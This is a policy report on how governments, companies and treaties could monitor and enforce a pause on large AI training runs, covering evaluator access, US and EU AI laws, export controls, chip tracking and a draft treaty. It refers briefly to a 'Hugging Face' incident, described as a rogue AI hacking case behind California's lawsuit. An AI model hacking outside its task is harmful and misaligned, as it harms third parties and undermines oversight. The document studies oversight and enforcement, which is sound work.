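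On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's work covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of activity a pause would restrict.

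The terms differ for each organization. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the deal. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

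Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

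Access to employees matters because logs can be too long to read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. One member, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Employees could point investigators to the right records, but only if they felt safe doing so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

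Neither company has said that evaluators can halt a run. If METR's staff saw OpenAI cross an agreed limit, they could tell its managers and, after any disclosure period, the public. That might embarrass the company into stopping, but it could also come too late. A 29-day run would be over by the time a report came out a month after the limit was crossed.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It followed a June executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government early access to new models and gave the National Security Agency a central role (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

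The Accord's wording is weak. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement four layers of controls and audits, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding." These details come from Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone who worked at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee reviews foreign investments for security risks and can make companies accept conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, and it must be possible to verify, monitor and enforce them.

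The Accord does poorly on each part of this test.

An effective agreement would change what companies do. The Accord sets no limit on training and, as Homeland Security Newswire observes, leaves companies' commercial reasons for developing stronger models in place. It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it as a reason for admitting assessors in November.

An auditor can verify compliance only with a definite promise. For example, an auditor can establish whether a company trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but can hardly establish whether its executives believe the company should have good controls.

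The Accord encourages each company to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which would do the monitoring. CNBC notes that nobody has settled who pays these auditors, how much they may see or who they report to. A company could presumably replace an auditor it found too strict.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. The signatories accepted no penalty, and a company that dismissed its auditor would face only criticism. Anthropic's August call for coordinated pacing asked for a mechanism that was "lawful, verifiable, effective." The CFIUS test adds "enforceable," which matters most here, although a mechanism without enforcement might not stay effective for long.

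### When a state sues

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences, because general laws forbid businesses from misleading the public. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company's safety assurances were deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

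A court order to monitor training and secure the test environments would affect OpenAI more than fines would, because defying it could put the company in contempt of court. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026) and counts 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If a court treated each incident as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, though it could count violations in other ways and reach a far larger sum.

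Bonta filed four months after the attack, and the court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law. A lawsuit like this can change how a company trains its next model, but it is a poor way to interrupt a training run that will finish in a few weeks.

### What the AI laws allow

Several governments have also written laws specifically for AI developers. The table compares four of them.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who can investigate | Strongest measure |
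|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | European Commission | Restriction or withdrawal from the EU market; fines |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | Attorney general | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
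| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety protocols, incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessments and algorithm filings for services that can influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service |

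A developer that passes any of the FLOP thresholds in the table has to publish or report more, but may continue training. The 10,000 H100s in the example data center would take about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

#### The EU: control over the market

The European Commission has the widest formal powers of the Western regulators in the table. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, though the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

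The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act mainly concern models that people in the EU can use. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission may hear of a training run before it ends. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is hard to see how the Commission could order a developer to stop training. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

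The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

Whether this deters the company depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose a pause law carried the same maximum fine of €600 million, and finishing a banned run would put the company ahead of its rivals and earn it an extra €1 billion after costs. Even if it were certain to pay the full fine, it would come out €400 million ahead. If it thought the chance of paying was 50%, it would expect to come out €700 million ahead. The fine would deter it only if the run would earn less than €600 million, or less than €300 million at a 50% chance of paying.

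Losing access to the market could be much more expensive than a fine. If the same company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a complete ban on its sales there would cost it about €417 million a month and exceed the maximum fine within about six weeks. A ban on one model would cost less, since the company could keep selling older ones. It also wouldn't stop the company from using a model internally to speed up its own research.

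#### California and New York: reports and fines

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Developers in California normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law expressly allows officials to halt training. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of turnover.

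The reports could still help a monitoring platform. Investigators can check a developer's conduct against its published safety framework, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. But California does not require developers to monitor models during training. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company has asked the state to add that requirement, along with stronger security throughout development. The amendment would give regulators more information about a dangerous run, but they would still need authority under another law to stop it.

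#### China: inspection by the state

Chinese officials have broad access to the companies they regulate. The 2023 measures let them inspect a generative AI service and require the provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, explain how its algorithms work, and give technical support. If a violation is serious, or the provider refuses to correct it, officials can order the provider to suspend the service. The measures don't apply to research that a company has not offered to the public, so like the EU's Act, they mainly cover services rather than training runs.

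The more important limit for an international pause is that the measures give access only to Chinese authorities, whose officials must keep state and trade secrets confidential. Foreign inspectors get no right to enter a data center, install a network tap or return the following month. The Chinese government could therefore know a great deal about a company's training run while other governments had to rely on its account of what it found. Foreign inspectors would need continuing access under a separate agreement between states.

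### Cloud providers as agents of enforcement

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. If a developer ignores an order to stop, the regulator can order the provider to refuse it service.

The provider could carry out such an order in four steps:

1. It matches the developer named in the order to its accounts, including those of subsidiaries and resellers.
2. It ends the jobs that the order covers and cancels the passwords and digital keys that would restart them.
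3. It locks the saved copies of the half-trained model in its storage and preserves the usage records as evidence.
4. It refuses new large orders from the same customer until the regulator lifts the restriction.

The third step makes this more useful than cutting the power, because after a power cut the developer can reload its last saved copy and carry on. If the provider holds that copy and locks it in time, the developer has to start over, unless it has stored another copy elsewhere.

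A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, Amazon suspended the social network Parler about a day after notifying it. Parler was offline for weeks and then returned through another host. A developer that lost access to 10,000 H100s would have more trouble than Parler did finding a replacement, because few companies have that many to spare. But the regulator would still have to notify every large provider, or the developer could resume the training run with another one. The developer could also split the run among several providers in advance.

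Cloud providers have reasons to hesitate before cutting off a large AI developer. The developer may be their best customer, and a provider could be sued for breach of contract if it cut the developer off by mistake. A law could remove that legal risk by protecting providers that follow an order in good faith, and could fine those that do not comply. The law would also have to make providers check who their customers are, since an order against a named company will not work if the account belongs to a shell company.

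Enforcing a pause through compute providers fails when the developer is its own provider. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so a regulator would have to direct its orders to Google itself or to the power company. The method also doesn't work on foreign providers, which are a matter for export controls.

### What a domestic pause law would need

A government that wanted to enforce a compute pause at home would need five powers that current laws supply only in part.

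A domestic pause law would first need a limit clear enough for a regulator to tell when a company has broken it. A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP needs to define what counts as one run. Otherwise, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^24, rename the saved model and continue, or share the work with three partners. The definition also determines which stages of training count. OpenAI's summer pauses covered reinforcement learning but left some smaller-scale training running. A law that counted only the first stage of training would have missed the reinforcement learning that OpenAI considered risky enough to stop.

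Officials would also need access that the company cannot narrow. They should be able to enter without notice, choose which employees to interview, read internal messages and leave instruments in place between visits. Employees who talk to them would need protection from dismissal. Evaluators already do some of this at Anthropic, so the practical obstacles are probably manageable, but that arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it.

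Someone must be able to stop a run before all the facts are known. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good model because the activity stops unless staff can rule out a breach. A regulator could have a similar power to order a 72-hour stop, during which the operator would have to produce its records. The example data center would lose three days, about a tenth of its 29-day run, which is tolerable if the suspicion was reasonable. But most first alarms would be false, so the law should require a second, independent sign of a violation before the regulator can order a stop.

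Penalties have to exceed what a company gains by breaking the pause. A fine that grows each day the training run continues would do this better than one with a fixed maximum, and so would an order to surrender the profits, like the one California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking against OpenAI. A court could also forbid the company to use the model. As a precedent, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum required it to delete face recognition models built with users' photos. Even if hidden copies survived, a company that could never openly sell the model would lose much of the reward.

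Finally, a judge must be able to review the order quickly, because a mistaken or politically motivated stop could do serious damage. Suppose the regulator stops a run on day 20, with nine days of training left. If an appeal automatically suspended the order, the operator would finish the run before the court ruled. A better rule would keep the stop in force for a few days, require a hearing within that time, and compensate the company if it wins. The judge could examine trade secrets in a closed session.

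With these powers, a regulator could stop the 10-megawatt data center if a private company ran it, but the law might well exempt one that the army ran, as the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

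## What can export controls and sanctions enforce?

Governments have no court that can order another country's army to switch off its data center. Export controls can make it harder for the army to buy chips by restricting the supply of chips, chipmaking equipment and some services. Sanctions can punish named people, companies or governments, including companies that help the army, usually by freezing their assets and barring others from doing business with them. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so US law matters most for both.

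### Two laws, two agencies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government require a license for sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licenses and investigates violations. The rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so BIS can stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese buyer even if the chips never enter the United States.

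Sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad and issues an order describing whom the government may punish. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then decides who fits the description. To enforce a compute pause with sanctions, the President would probably have to issue a new order that listed breaking the compute limit as grounds.

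| Stage | Export controls (BIS) | Sanctions (OFAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tips, customs data, exporters' records, visits to the buyer | Intelligence, bank records, public sources |
| Decision | BIS refuses a license, or a committee from several departments votes to put the buyer on the Entity List | OFAC finds that the target fits the President's order, after consulting other departments |
| First effect | Suppliers need a license to sell to the buyer | Banks freeze the target's US assets, and Americans must stop dealing with it |
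| Action against those who disobey | BIS fines them or the Justice Department prosecutes | OFAC fines them or the Justice Department prosecutes |

Under either law, the maximum civil fine is roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The Entity List restricts only a company's supplies, not its money or bank accounts, though it is easy to mistake for a sanctions list because it names companies.

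Monitoring contributes to the first row of the table. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar writes that these methods "detect violations rather than enforce compliance on their own." Officials still have to investigate each suspicion and act when they confirm a violation. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology for this work. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar says would not fully close the gap.

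### What could they do to a violator?

Suppose the platform reports on day 30 that the army's data center has passed 10^25 FLOP, and the US government responds the same day with every measure it has.

An embargo on new chips would not stop the run, and refusing to supply spare parts would wear the data center down only slowly. If 5% of its chips failed each year and the army could not replace them, the data center would lose about 40 of its 10,000 H100s in the next 29 days and still have more than three quarters of them after five years.

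Cutting off rented computing power would stop a run in a foreign cloud much faster, but a government planning a violation would have good reason to use its own chips.

Sanctions could freeze the foreign accounts of the companies that built or supplied the site and make banks afraid to handle their payments. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. An army has few foreign accounts to freeze, though its suppliers may have many. In the earlier model of the decision to cheat, sanctions increase the penalty, L, but leave the chance of stopping the run, s, at zero.

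Export controls are more effective before a country breaks a pause than after. A country that never acquired 290,000 H100s cannot reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A country cut off from new chips also falls behind. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, that country's share would shrink to two fifths of its original size after one year and about a sixth after two. This is a large handicap in a race, but a compute pause sets a fixed limit, which a country can exceed with old chips no matter how many new ones other countries own.

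### The H200 rule

The H200 is the best chip from the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, and an expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations called it six times better than the best chip then available to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a license to sell one there. On January 13 it switched to reviewing each application separately. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, set out the main conditions:

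- The sale must not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- Total shipments to China must not exceed 50% of equivalent shipments to US customers.
- The seller must identify the downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized remote access.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

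Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. They think the conditions will be hard to enforce because American officials have little power inside China, where a buyer can redirect chips after import or use a shell company to hide the real user. Sales also depend on Beijing, which has reportedly approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer purchased Chinese chips as well.

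The rule still stood in early December 2026, but Nvidia had told investors in November that it no longer sold licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Some chips may have reached China before then. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks allege that Nvidia received approval to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese entities, some with reported military ties, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*.

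### How long does it take to act against a smuggler?

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents and Singapore police have inspected sites and interviewed a Megaspeed executive. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

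According to press reports summarized in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Commerce then paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days over his ties to the same Megaspeed executive. On November 23, Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities, 18 months after it had asked for the records. In that time, the example data center could have completed its 29-day run almost 19 times. The criminal investigation has not yet led to a reported conviction.

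Other cases are larger but no further along. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report from Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the goods, or $5 billion in a case that size. A fine that large would ruin most resellers, but it deters them only if they expect to pay it. A reseller who made a 20% profit on smuggled servers would lose money on average once the chance of paying the maximum fine passed about 10%.

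In March 2012 Reuters reported that ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had sold Iran's largest telephone company a surveillance system with American components. American officials investigated, and in March 2017 ZTE, which had shipped American goods to Iran until 2016, pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, and the department lifted the ban in July.

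ZTE collapsed so fast because it could not make anything without a steady supply of American parts. A data center with its chips already installed does not need such a supply, at least for the length of a training run.

### Can officials follow a chip after it ships?

The simplest remote check of a chip's location uses timing. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server records the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the key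 and using it to reply from somewhere closer to the server.

Tang and Tran report that early versions can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, so a chip near a border may cause a false alarm or a missed violation. They recommend using the method to decide which chips to investigate first, such as those that stop responding or turn up in an unexpected country. Avellar suggests following up such anomalies with a video walkthrough or a visit. The method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not switched on.

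The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected a chip had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But the department could choose the mechanism, and one option is "periodic on-site audits." Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand.

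The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where their chips are.

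The bill was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, along with two others:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and could then impose the limits on foreign companies directly.

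Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

### Chips that nobody has to smuggle

A location check on a data center in Malaysia would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting every chip in it. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two fifths of China's AI compute.

On November 16 BIS issued a rule restricting the rental of chips to Chinese companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the owner of a large stock of chips may now rent them the equivalent of only about 800 H100s without a license. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in data centers, because an operator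 may need a license to start using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

At the efficiency assumed earlier, 800 H100s need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the cap would hold back a violator who used one provider. A violator who rented up to the cap from thirteen providers could finish in four weeks, if they could make distant sites work on one run. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted noted that if a customer can split a job among ten clusters, regulators may have to set their threshold ten times lower. Providers would then have to compare accounts, payments and timing to spot coordinated work, which would expose many lawful customers to closer scrutiny.

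The rule does not apply inside the United States. McGuire expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to Northern Virginia until the government closes that gap. He thinks Commerce already has the authority to do so. Tang and Tran are less certain. They point out that a regulator can attach conditions to a chip when it leaves the country, but a foreigner who uses a chip in Virginia over the internet has not exported anything in the ordinary sense.

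The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by giving Commerce power over remote access itself. The House has passed it, but the Senate had not as of mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It is not one of the three bills congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defense package, although the AI Overwatch Act contains some provisions on remote access. Nvidia warned its customers about the bill and said it would stop selling to any that rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies.

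Legal authority over remote access to chips would probably do more to enforce a compute pause than better chip tracking would. A cloud provider can stop a running job when ordered to, but officials who locate a smuggled chip in China still have to persuade somebody there to switch it off.

### Who controls the country that imposes the controls?

American export controls do not stop an American company from training a model at home. If the US government approved of a banned training run, other countries would have to apply their own pressure. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, Taiwan could withhold TSMC's chips, and China could withhold rare earths, but the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for much of their security.

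A government that imposes export controls can also sell exemptions from them. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20%. By December the administration had approved sales of the more powerful H200. A violator that knew about this, or about the ZTE case, could reasonably hope to buy its way out of an embargo.

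China is meanwhile making more of its own chips. A US official put Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 advanced AI chips, and other estimates were closer to a million, according to the Washington Examiner. Even if each chip had only half the computing power of an H100, 200,000 of them would match ten data centers like the one in the example. Controls have also failed to block some foreign supply. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million chiplets, which it assembles into AI processors, according to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief.

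Rhodium Group estimates that firm controls on smuggling and remote access, along with an end to H200 licenses, would double the US lead in computing power over Chinese companies from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. Controls on chipmaking equipment are the main way to slow that production, and they take years to work. At either growth rate, Chinese companies would have far more than 10,000 H100s, which is enough to exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

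### Trading controls for a slowdown

The controls could also provide leverage in negotiations. In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

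A small calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to China if the United States eases its controls in return, and nothing if the United States keeps them and stays ahead. Racing is worth 2. If China thinks there is a probability q that the United States will keep its word, it gains by agreeing when

4q > 2, or q > 1/2.

If throttling would reduce the value of racing to 1, China gains by agreeing when q is above 1/4. The threat of throttling makes up for some missing trust, but not all of it. A government that puts q at 0.2 expects 0.8 from the deal and 1 from racing, so it will refuse.

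The threat also has to be credible, and recent evidence suggests it may not be. Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was effective enough to make Trump back down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China's commerce ministry promised within a day to take countermeasures against the November rule. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that the truce on Chinese rare earth restrictions expires on January 10, 2027.

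Congress may soon write a ban on Blackwell sales into law. Beijing would then have less reason to think a president will drop the ban under pressure. But a president also couldn't lift it early in exchange for a slowdown unless the law allowed it or Congress agreed. That would make Goldstein and Salib's bargain harder to offer, because it requires controls that someone can credibly promise to remove.

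Critics reply that controls imposed for advantage have already lowered q. The United States began restricting AI chip exports in 2022, long before any American leader proposed a shared slowdown, and many supporters of tighter controls openly want to preserve the US lead. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the American debate about slowing AI as "fear-mongering." Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes a telecom analyst as saying of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Sputnik took the quote from China's state-run Global Times, so it is better evidence of Beijing's public message than of its officials' beliefs.

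Private conversations suggest a similar suspicion. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting in Beijing at which an American visitor mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, reaches the opposite conclusion to Goldstein and Salib. It argues that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest and aim only to show each side what the other fears, because a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster has already warned that such talks could become another form of containment. Separating the two would protect the talks, but the United States would give up the main thing it could offer in return for a binding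 limit.

The Center for American Progress argues that a deal on pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. This is persuasive about China's compliance, which a monitoring platform could check, but less so about the American side of Goldstein and Salib's bargain, because no instrument can check in advance whether the next president will restore the controls. The two governments could reduce this problem by moving in small steps, with the United States easing one restriction each time inspectors confirmed one stage of the slowdown. China would then never risk much more than the latest step, so q would only need to be high enough to justify that risk.

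## How could a treaty turn a finding into action?

If the United States and China agreed on a slowdown, a treaty could settle in advance much of what governments would otherwise have to improvise after a violation. It could set a limit that applies to every member, give inspectors a legal right to enter data centers, name a body to decide whether someone has broken the limit, and list the consequences.

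A treaty organization usually has no police or army of its own. If it votes for an embargo, it relies on each member's customs officers to stop the shipments.

### What MIRI's draft would require

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written out such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These are its rules on training:

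| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Developers already train models above the draft's limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft restricts further training instead of recalling them.

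The draft also covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government must find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It must update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Clusters this small are hard to find, so the rule depends heavily on honest declarations and domestic police work.

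Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy, approves the budget and authorizes inspections of suspected sites. The Coalition Technical Body does the monitoring. It can order a pause in training if the model shows worrying capabilities, and operators must power down any chips whose use it cannot verify. In an emergency, its director-general can change a compute limit for 30 days without waiting for the Council.

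American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve a run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP in writing before it starts, so either country can block a lawful run. Either country can also prevent the Council from responding to an unlawful run, because the Council acts only by consensus and either member can veto any decision of the technical body.

### One breach, from report to response

In this example, the army of a treaty member outside the Council has secretly built the 10-megawatt data center and started a training run. With 10,000 H100s, the run passes 10^24 FLOP on day 3. The same day, the technical body reports that satellite images and a whistleblower point to an undeclared site. Where the draft sets no deadline, the dates below are based on everyone moving quickly.

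1. Day 3: The technical body sends its evidence to the United States and China. An intelligence agency with better images may keep them back to protect its methods. The treaty obliges the host government to halt the run, but that government may deny that the run exists.
2. Day 4: Another member raises a formal concern. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. It can use all five and then claim that the site mines cryptocurrency.
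3. Day 9: The concerned member requests a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The United States and China must both agree. Either can refuse to protect an ally, or ask for more evidence.
4. Day 11: The Council approves the visit, and the host has 24 hours to open the site. It can keep the gate shut or reject the proposed inspectors, because the draft requires both the inspected and the requesting government to accept the team.
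5. Day 15: The inspectors report after three days on site. The Council must then agree by consensus that the host has broken the treaty.
6. Day 18: The Council can require more monitoring, demand that the host surrender its chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Governments that voted for sanctions may still be slow to impose them, and others may keep trading.
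7. Day 21: The first sanctions take effect, or a government orders an attack.

By day 21 the run has used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times the limit. Twenty-one days would be very fast for diplomacy, and a refusal at any step could stop the process. But the draft allows a member with credible evidence to bypass these steps and take Protective Action on its own, though outside emergencies it should try measures such as sanctions first.

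If the army were American or Chinese, the accused government would sit on the Council and could block both the inspection and the ruling, because the draft makes no exception for a Council member accused of a breach. The other power would have only its own intelligence, sanctions and Protective Actions.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a violator cannot block one alone. But governments have been reluctant to use this power. The convention took effect in 1997, and by 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection.

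A violator could also withdraw from the treaty. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must remove or disable all its covered clusters. A government that wants to train a banned model has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention kill switches that each side could install in the other's data centers, but leave them out of the draft.

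### Do governments enforce treaties equally well at home?

Each treaty member would have to control its own companies, laboratories and armed forces. NIPP's 2026 article argues that states differ in how faithfully they enforce treaties at home. If so, the same compute limit would restrain some countries more than others, and a government that enforced it strictly could fall behind one that did not.

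The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975 while running a large secret program to make them, as Russia acknowledged in 1992. The United States, however, passed laws to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol to its own companies. Scher and colleagues cite these laws as precedents for controlling private AI firms.

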